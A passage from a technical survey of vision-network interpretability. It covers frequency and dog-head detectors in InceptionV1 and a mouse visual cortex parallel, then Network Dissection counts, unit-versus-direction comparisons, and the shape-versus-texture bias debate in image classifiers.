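### The same units in other networks

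Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If it is true, an explanation of a strange unit in one network would carry over to others. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with every new model.

High-low frequency detectors are among the better evidence that different networks learn the same features. Besides InceptionV1, Schubert and colleagues found individual units of this kind in three other convolutional classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Their relative depth, the layer's position divided by the total number of layers, was about 29% in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and about 33% in InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. In each network the detectors covered the full circle of orientations. The researchers also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene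 photographs.

Similar responses alone are weak evidence that two units detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues note that a fur detector and a whole-dog detector would respond to many of the same photographs. Researchers therefore also have to show that the units are built in the same way. Schubert and colleagues did this for one step of the circuit by factorising the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In all three networks, they found a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group, again with nearly opposite maps.

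These networks have different architectures, but all are convolutional and learned from photographs, which share blurred backgrounds. The comparison also covers only a few low-level features, so it does not establish whether features in later layers recur as reliably. In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal", and the 2021 work extends it for one family of units.

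### A parallel in mouse visual cortex

In 2020 Olah and colleagues speculated that artificial networks might reveal features that biologists had not yet found in brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding such a feature in brains would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later found something similar in mice, as reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used this model to generate 20 images per neuron, making the images as different from one another as possible while keeping each one's predicted response at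 85% or more of the best image's. The procedure closely resembles feature visualisation with a diversity term.

The next day, the researchers tested the images on the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, slightly below the prediction. The result confirms that the model had found images that excite living neurons.

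For many neurons, the images divided the receptive field, the part of the scene that affects the neuron, into two areas. The neuron responded to any crop of a preferred texture in one area, but responded well only to one fixed pattern in the other. About 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons preferred higher frequencies in the texture area than in the fixed-pattern area.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether such neurons respond to object boundaries, using the model in place of the mice. They took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and its background with gratings. Of the modelled neurons, 99.1% responded most to a crop containing a boundary. The preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulations of the two textbook types of visual neuron, simple and complex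 cells, mostly preferred a single grating, so the procedure does not make every neuron appear to prefer boundaries.

The published paper says that this arrangement "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), went further in a sentence that suggested universal visual representations govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits that sentence.

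The more cautious wording fits the results better. The mouse neurons respond to a particular texture beside a particular pattern, whereas the units in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail in general beside smoothness in general. The boundary results also come from a model that is itself a convolutional network. Both systems respond more strongly when one side has finer detail than the other, and both could plausibly use this to separate objects from backgrounds. The agreement is still notable because the researchers found it by searching for whatever images excited the neurons, not by testing for this feature.

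### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Frequency detectors are in layers close to the pixels, where features are simple. A circuit for dog heads in later layers of InceptionV1 is unfamiliar in a different way. Each of its components has a name, but nobody listing the parts would divide them up the way the network does.

Olah and colleagues found that the network has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, whereas a person listing the parts of a dog would write "head" once. The two sets of units form mirrored pathways through three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. Both pathways then excite units in a later layer, which respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

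The network could have used a simpler circuit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Detecting left-facing and right-facing heads separately allows it to use position. For instance, the units for a head joined to a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Position also matters in the final step, where the areas in which left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final units extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts converge on the same point.

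Olah and colleagues based this account on the weights and on pictures of what the units respond to. Some connections bypass the two pathways, and in 2020 the researchers still planned to test their explanation by editing the weights, so it is less well supported than the account of the curve detectors. It does suggest that even a complete list of the parts a network uses can leave out how the network works. An auditor who labelled all these units "dog head" would be right about each one but would miss the division by direction.

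### How typical these cases are

People can learn to understand a feature they would never have listed, but it can take considerable work. Researchers studying curve detectors expected to spend a week on them and spent months. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by high-low frequency detectors, and found them simple only in retrospect.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the examples were easy. The curve detectors and high-low detectors are both in the first two blocks, close enough to the pixels that a researcher can trace the weights most of the way back. They also respond to properties such as angle, radius and frequency, which a computer can easily draw in test images. Both come in families of rotated copies, so a researcher can check an explanation of one unit against the others. An unfamiliar unit near the output may have no such family, and researchers can't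 draw test images for a property until they have guessed what it is.

Selection makes the problem worse, because researchers write articles about units they managed to explain. Neither the 2020 essay nor the 2021 study reports how many units its authors could not explain. The fifteen high-low detectors are about 6% of the 256 units in their block.

Olah and colleagues reply that thousands of hours studying individual units persuaded them that the typical unit, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. Their judgment is informed, but they also proposed the explanations, and Olah himself estimated that his team understood only about 30% of the network's units quite well.

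"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" acknowledges that drawing test images for high-level features takes a lot of effort, but argues that reading the weights remains practical. The dog-head circuit supports this argument, though the paper also calls units that respond to several unrelated things a major challenge for its approach.

Later work has mainly clarified the early layers. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to them and found that at least some units that were uninterpretable alone contribute to interpretable features. Further up the network, Bozoukov (2025) studied how related features gather in the same branch of a block in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Bozoukov found examples in blocks 4a to 4e, but described the phenomenon in the later layers as "still an enigma".

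## Counting how many units match labelled parts and objects

Researchers have explained high-low frequency detectors and dog-head circuits, but finding out what share of a network's units resemble them requires scoring every unit in a layer the same way, including those that are hard to interpret. Two groups have done this. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a long list of labelled concepts. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked only for parts of objects, then asked people what the other units were doing. Their counts describe AlexNet, VGG-16 and other classifiers of that period, not current vision models.

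### From highlighted pixels to a score

The comparison needs photographs in which people have marked where things are. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 234 parts, 468 scenes, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel on a black cat's front leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". People outlined the objects and parts without looking at any network's units, so this is the closest large-scale version of the test for natural parts.

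For each unit, the program runs every photograph through the network and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It then enlarges the unit's activation grid to the size of the photograph and highlights the pixels above that level. If $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ highlights in photograph $\mathbf{x}$, and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of pixels with label $c$, the overlap score is

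$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k(\mathbf{x})\cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

This is the intersection over union, or IoU, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sums cover all photographs that have labels of the same category as $c$. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If it passed for several concepts, the researchers kept only the concept with the highest score.

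Suppose the photographs contain a million pixels, of which 10,000 show wheels. The unit highlights 0.5% of them all, or 5,000 pixels. If 1,000 of those are on wheels, the union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 1,000 = 14,000 pixels and the score is about 0.07. The unit passes as a wheel detector, even though four fifths of the pixels it highlights are not on wheels and it misses nine tenths of the wheel area. It would still pass with 577 pixels on wheels. That threshold is lenient but well above chance, since only about 50 of 5,000 randomly scattered pixels would fall on wheels.

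The score also depends on how much of the photographs a concept covers. If cats' pupils took up 100 of the million pixels, a unit that highlighted all of them would score at most 100/5,000, or 0.02, and fail. If sky took up 200,000 pixels, a unit that highlighted only sky would score 0.025 and also fail. Very small parts and very large regions can therefore go unmatched however accurately a unit detects them.

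### Matches by layer, network and kind of concept

Bau and colleagues first checked their labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. In earlier work, raters had described each unit after seeing the image patches that excited it most. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if other raters agreed with its description, then asked whether Network Dissection's automatic label also fitted. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the work, broke the interpretable units down by kind:

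| Layer | Units | Interpretable to raters | Object units | Part units | Texture units | Colour units | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 59% | 2 | 0 | 19 | 36 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 49% | 22 | 0 | 53 | 45 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 64% | 109 | 13 | 64 | 44 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 67% | 127 | 17 | 72 | 19 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 76% | 114 | 16 | 23 | 12 | 71% |

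The last column covers only the interpretable units. In conv5, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194 interpretable units, or a little over half of all units in the layer. The human evaluation was also less strict than the test for natural parts, because raters saw the images that activated each unit most strongly before anyone described the unit.

Colour and texture units make up most of the interpretable units in the first two layers, and object units become the largest group from conv3 onwards. Part units are rare in every layer, with 16 of 256 in conv5. This may partly reflect the task, because the network classifies scenes such as kitchens and ski resorts, in which a whole oven or tree is one component.

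To compare networks, the researchers counted distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer instead of units. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and training on scenes produced more concepts than training on ImageNet. Dividing the count by the number of units in the layer puts VGG-16 first. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by adding colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

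The number of matched units in a layer can be much larger than the number of distinct concepts they match. According to *Learned Features*, 193 of the 512 units (38%) in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet matched no concept. Of the 319 that did, 91 were labelled "dog", so together they added only one distinct concept to the total.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They highlighted the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and replaced human labels with a segmentation model, a second network that labels every pixel. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours.

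The count of 22 parts calls for some caution. To look for more part detectors, the researchers divided the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a part. With 335 kinds of object, these halves would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels, but few people would mark the left half of a sofa, for example, as one of its parts. The segmentation model was also imprecise, with an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts when tested against labelled data.

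### A search for ears, wheels and torsos

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set a harder test, using a dataset that labels 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a horse's ear and a bicycle's wheel. Their network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, then retrained to detect objects. They counted each peak in a unit's activation grid as a guess that the part was there. A guess was right if its box overlapped the real part's box with an IoU of at least 0.4. They scored the guesses by average precision, which is out of 100 and rises as a unit finds more instances of the part and falls with false alarms.

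They also made the test easier for the network. They cropped each photograph to the object and tested on photographs the network had already trained on. For every pairing of unit and part, they fitted a correction that moved and resized the guessed box. Without it, the box is far too large for an ear, because a conv5 unit draws on most of the object. The best single unit in conv5 averaged 6.1 across the 105 parts without the correction and 19.0 with it.

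The last experiment tested combinations of units. For each part, a search algorithm started with 200 random combinations and recombined the better ones over 100 generations. In conv5, the chosen combinations averaged about 19 units and raised the mean score to 24.2. Using all 256 units at once lowered it to 9.2, because irrelevant units added false alarms.

A part counted as present in the network if its best combination scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts passed. When a combination only had to find more than half of a part's instances, regardless of false alarms, 71 parts passed. So for many parts, the network has units that usually respond when the part is there but also respond to many other things.

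Scores varied widely between parts. A single unit scored 58.2 for human heads, and adding other units did not improve the score. The best combination for bicycle wheels scored 63.2, while those for cats' eyes and human feet scored 5.6 and 2.6. Larger parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score. Wheels and heads scored well despite being fairly small, probably because they help to identify the object.

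An AlexNet trained on scenes had a mean score of only 18.1. This fits the small number of part units that raters found in the scene classifier, even though training on scenes produced more distinct concepts overall.

### What the unmatched units were doing

A dataset of parts can't show that a unit responds to something the dataset doesn't include. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore had two annotators look at all 256 units in conv5. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that object that activated the unit most, with the active areas highlighted. If the highlighted areas in at least seven photographs showed the same thing, the annotator named it.

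On average across kinds of object, 7% of the units responded to a part and 3% to background such as grass or road. Another 10% responded to something else the annotators could identify, most often a colour or texture. Some of these units responded to coherent areas whose boundaries differ from the ones people draw: a piece of a part, several parts together, or a part and the background beside it. For about 78% of the units, the annotators found nothing consistent.

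The annotators judged each unit separately for each kind of object, so the last figure does not mean that 78% of the units never respond to anything recognisable. A unit that detects birds' wings would probably look meaningless in its ten strongest photographs of cars. For the scene classifier, raters saw each unit's strongest patches from any photograph and found 76% of conv5 units interpretable. Judging units across all photographs rather than one kind of object at a time probably explains much of the gap, though the networks and raters also differed.

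One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested that it responded to several types of stimulus, possibly because of some "higher order stimulus of which humans are not aware". Any shared property might be an ordinary one, since wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground. As with the unit for cats, foxes and cars, we cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the triggers share a property.

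The researchers also measured how much each unit mattered to the network's decisions by setting it to zero and recording how far the score for the correct object fell. On average, only nine of the 256 units clearly affected the score for any one kind of object. Removing those nine together lowered the average score by 48.6 points from its original 69.2, whereas removing all the others lowered it by 28.8.

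These influential units were much easier to recognise than the rest. The annotators linked 40% of them to parts, 4% to background and 30% to other concepts, but could identify nothing in 18%. Concentrating on the most influential units therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar features but does not remove it.

### Single units against random directions

All these counts start with single units, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already concluded in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that single units were no better than random directions in activation space for inspecting a layer. They collected the images that produced the strongest response from a unit, then did the same for random directions. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, much as those for one unit shared a diagonal stroke. Results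 from AlexNet were similar.

Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating the axes of activation space. They took the 256 activations $f(\mathbf{x})$ in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each axis of the rotated layer $Qf(\mathbf{x})$ is a weighted mixture of all the original units. Nothing is lost, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^{\top}$ reverses the rotation. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, then

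$$g\big(Q^{\top}Qf(\mathbf{x})\big)=g\big(f(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

and every prediction stays the same. If most directions were as interpretable as units, the number of matched concepts should have stayed about the same too. Instead, the rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The number fell steadily as the researchers turned the axes further from their original position.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn to use the mixed axes when the rotation is not undone for it. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, rotated their output and retrained the upper layers from random weights. Accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. A network can thus do about as well with axes that match far fewer human concepts, so one cannot tell from its accuracy which kind it has.

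Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, considerably lowered the number of matched concepts, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they did not test this.

The 2013 and 2017 results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a handful of the strongest images by eye, while Network Dissection scored each direction over a whole dataset. A direction can match a concept clearly in its top images but much less clearly in the rest. For example, Zhou and colleagues found a mixed direction whose strongest patches consistently showed heads, but it overlapped with heads across the dataset less than the best single unit did. Rotation also left about a fifth of the matched concepts in place, so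 some random directions do match concepts.

*Feature Visualization* takes a middle position that fits both results. It reports that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than units do. This is an impression rather than a count, and the random directions it displays were chosen because they looked interpretable.

The rotation experiment gives a good reason to look at units before random directions, but it does not show that units are the best directions, because nobody searched for better ones. The overlap score would also work for other directions, since it needs only one number at each position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for testing such explanations, defines a unit more broadly as any single number computed from the input, including directions and the features of sparse autoencoders.

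### When the labels mislead

A unit can fail to match because the list lacks the right word, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, so an unmatched unit does not necessarily respond to something unnatural. In the study by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, annotators named 29 parts that were missing from the dataset, including familiar ones such as the neck of a bottle, the nose of an aeroplane and the grille of a car. On cows and horses they named the belly, where the dataset had only "torso".

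Missing labels affect the first layers most, because Broden's colours and textures cannot describe many simple patterns. In conv1 of the scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted the automatic label for only 37% of the units they could interpret. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors would probably score badly too, because Broden has no label for a change from fine detail to smoothness. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as left and right legs, so it would be poor at finding the separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dogs.

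A match can also be misleading, because the unit may respond equally to something else. Suppose cats and cars each cover 10,000 of a million pixels, and a unit highlights 2,500 pixels of each. Its score for each label is 2,500/(5,000 + 10,000 − 2,500), or 0.2. That is five times the cut-off, but Network Dissection would record only one of the two labels. A real unit in GoogLeNet responded to both jets and white ellipsoids.

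A unit with a modest score can still be a good detector. In the 2020 study, the unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of 9.0% with aeroplanes in scene photographs. But a threshold on its strongest activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, against 50% for guessing. The IoU may be low partly because the unit's 14×14 grid is too coarse to trace a wing and the reference outlines came from an imperfect model.

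The number of units that pass depends on the cut-off, so the share of unmatched units in VGG, 38%, would be different at 0.02 or 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed stable when they changed the cut-off, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to stating what fraction of one network's units match labelled concepts.

A match is also only a correlation between a unit's activity and a label. To test whether the matched units matter, Bau and colleagues set units in VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead reduced it only to 77.7%.

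*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the result from Bau and colleagues, because an average over hundreds of categories can hide a near-total loss of accuracy on one. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 ski-resort units, accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

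Removing a unit shows that it is necessary for a decision, but not that its label explains why. The snow unit might also respond to clouds or white walls, and setting it to zero removes those responses along with its response to snow. To support the label, a researcher would have to change only the snow in the photographs, or trace the unit's connections as the circuit studies did.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, that Network Dissection treats matching a listed concept as the same thing as being interpretable to people. For example, people can understand high-low frequency detectors, but Broden has no label for them. Their evidence comes from six vision transformers, in which close agreement with people's fine-grained judgements of similarity did not predict how well people could interpret the features. Broad agreement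 about categories was a better predictor. They did not compare Broden matches with human understanding in convolutional networks, so it remains open how often the two differ for units like those in AlexNet and VGG.

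## Texture and small patches in place of arranged parts

A unit that responds only to fur can overlap well with the label "dog" because fur covers most of a dog. People looking at pictures can also mistake a texture unit for an object detector. They could easily take InceptionV1's unit mixed4a:143, the fur-texture unit that also responded to a spoon, for a dog-head detector.

Block 4a is the third of nine blocks, so later units could combine the fur signal with eyes and a snout to detect a head. Researchers have to test the network's final labels to learn whether the whole network recognises dogs by their fur.

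### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks classify objects by shape or texture. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. If a network labels that image "elephant", it has used the texture.

The images were made with style transfer. This algorithm adjusts an image until its activations in a convolutional network resemble those of the cat photograph, and the Gram matrices of those activations, which do not record where patterns occur, resemble those of the elephant skin.

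The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, then combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. The score counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

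$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Followed shape | Followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks' answers clearly matched texture more often than shape, though nearly a third of InceptionV1's matched shape. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

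They then tested whether the bias toward texture comes from the architecture or from the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape if the training data make texture useless.

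The network trained on stylised photographs also worked on ordinary ones, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%. A network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the stylised ones.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

One reason ordinary ImageNet training might not teach shape is that the task hardly requires it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which they replaced most of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each position in the top layer draws on only a small square of the image. The network computes 2,048 features $f$ for each patch, converts them into a score for every category and averages the scores over all $P$ patches:

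$$\text{score}_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_k\cdot f(\text{patch}_p)$$

The order of the patches does not affect a BagNet's average. An image of five separate wheels would therefore give the network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, about as good as AlexNet, and 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues obtained similar results and also trained and tested BagNets on their stylised images:

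| Patch width | Share of the image's area | Top-5, ordinary ImageNet | Top-5, stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No limit (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The ordinary ImageNet results show that small patches contain enough information to classify most photographs, so a network can do well in training without learning how an object's parts fit together. The unrestricted ResNet-50 is several points more accurate, however.

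Small patches can contain natural parts as well as texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. They often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. An auditor could easily name a clean finger detector in a fish classifier, but it would still be a fault because fingers are not part of the fish.

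Two networks can arrive at the same label in different ways, so the accuracy of BagNets does not show that ordinary networks classify images as BagNets do. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared their behaviour more directly by covering separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, the effects of covering each one add up exactly to the effect of covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper networks.

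Covering the 100 small squares that most influenced a BagNet's output, about an eighth of the image, reduced the average probability of the leading category to 0.19 in VGG-16 but only to 0.39 in ResNet-152. VGG-16 again behaved more like a BagNet than the deeper ResNet-152 did.

A third test scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This is weaker evidence than the small drop suggests, because the algorithm matches Gram matrices of hidden activations and so largely preserves what such a network measures. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets.

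There is direct evidence that some units in InceptionV1, a network Brendel and Bethge did not test, use the arrangement of parts. A pure bag-of-patches model could not reproduce the car unit or the head-and-neck units that Olah and colleagues found, because these units depend on where the parts are. But we can't infer from these units how much the network's final labels depend on arrangement.

### Removing one cue at a time

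A network might classify an image with a cat's outline and elephant skin as an elephant, and still recognise an ordinary cat by its outline. On these grounds, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that cue-conflict images like this one measure which cue a network follows when cues disagree, but not which cue it needs.

They also object to the images and to the way people gave their answers. The transferred texture often brings colours and pieces of outline with it, and it also fills the background, so the texture category takes up more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

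Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall shape, while a 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges weakens texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

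| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

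For the ResNet-50 with basic training, the 6×6 shuffle hurt performance far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the seams of an 8×8 shuffle onto intact photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these images and 7% on fully shuffled ones. The seams alone therefore lower accuracy considerably, but rearranging the pieces lowers it much more.

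The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with roughly uniform statistics as texture, including a picture filled with bottles, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the contours of small parts as local shape. Much of what counts as texture under the first definition would count as local shape under the second.

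The two studies largely agree about overall layout. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, so it often didn't need the arrangement of large pieces. The studies disagree about the structure within those pieces. This disagreement matters for natural parts, because a beak is a natural part, unlike a patch of fur.

The features a network relies on also depend on what it classifies. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the ImageNet categories that depended unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on texture, and those trained on medical images often relied on colour. An auditor can't assume that findings about ImageNet classifiers apply to a medical one.

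### Whether the cuts were equally deep

Comparing the damage from shuffling and smoothing is fair only if both remove about the same amount of useful information. The 6×6 shuffle seems to have removed more, since people lost about 24% of their accuracy after it and only 2% after smoothing.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a manipulation is

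$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

They then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

The correction is useful, but it may not explain the whole reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the manipulations. Warping bends an object without cutting it up. Blurring softens both outlines and surfaces, and Burgert and colleagues found that it damaged shape more than their edge-preserving filter did. Blurring may also remove faint patterns that networks use but people cannot see. Even at example settings that the researchers had not matched for damage, four of the five networks lost more from blurring than from warping. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the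 manipulations, models and measurements they used.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead showed networks one cue at a time. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all its predictions, so a correct label ranked second scores 1/2 and one ranked hundredth scores 1/100. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

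ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Even people often found the cue-conflict textures hard to recognise, and their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced their categories between shape and texture, so their result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when that cue identifies the object, but doesn't measure how much it uses each in a typical photograph.

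Recent models tend to depend less on texture, although results for some models vary between tests. Kim and colleagues found that, on the original cue-conflict images, versions of DINOv2 relied more on shape, while versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, did not consistently rely more on either cue. Both relied more on shape on the new images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models still relied more on texture on a smaller cue-conflict set, and that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. On the suppression test, CLIP came closest to human scores, and Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks.

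The evidence for texture preference is strongest for older convolutional classifiers, including InceptionV1, on images where texture and shape conflict. It does not show that these classifiers ignore shape in ordinary photographs.

### A fur detector or a dog detector

All these tests measure the label a network assigns, which may not reflect what its units respond to. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that shape information can remain in a network's intermediate layers even when it does not determine the label. A network that classifies by texture may therefore still contain units that respond to shape. Fur detectors such as unit 143 may also exist in a network that classifies by shape.

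Olah and colleagues observe that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. The difference matters because a classifier that relied on fur texture to recognize dogs could mistake a sheepskin rug for a dog or miss a shaved dog.

An experiment can tell them apart by using images that separate the texture, the parts and their arrangement:

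| Image | Fur detector | Detector for dog parts in any order | Dog-head detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur with no dog | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Furry dog's head with its parts shuffled | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Clay model of a dog's head | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Unit 143 responded to the spoon, which is close to the first kind of image. This is good evidence that the unit can respond without a dog in the image. *Feature Visualization* doesn't describe an image of a dog's head without fur, so the unit might also respond to the shape of a head.

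A weak response to the clay head could mean only that the image is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers would need to compare it with the responses to other clay objects and to an ordinary dog. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to generate dog heads at different angles. Researchers could also render the same model with and without fur, which would change the texture while keeping the shape fixed.

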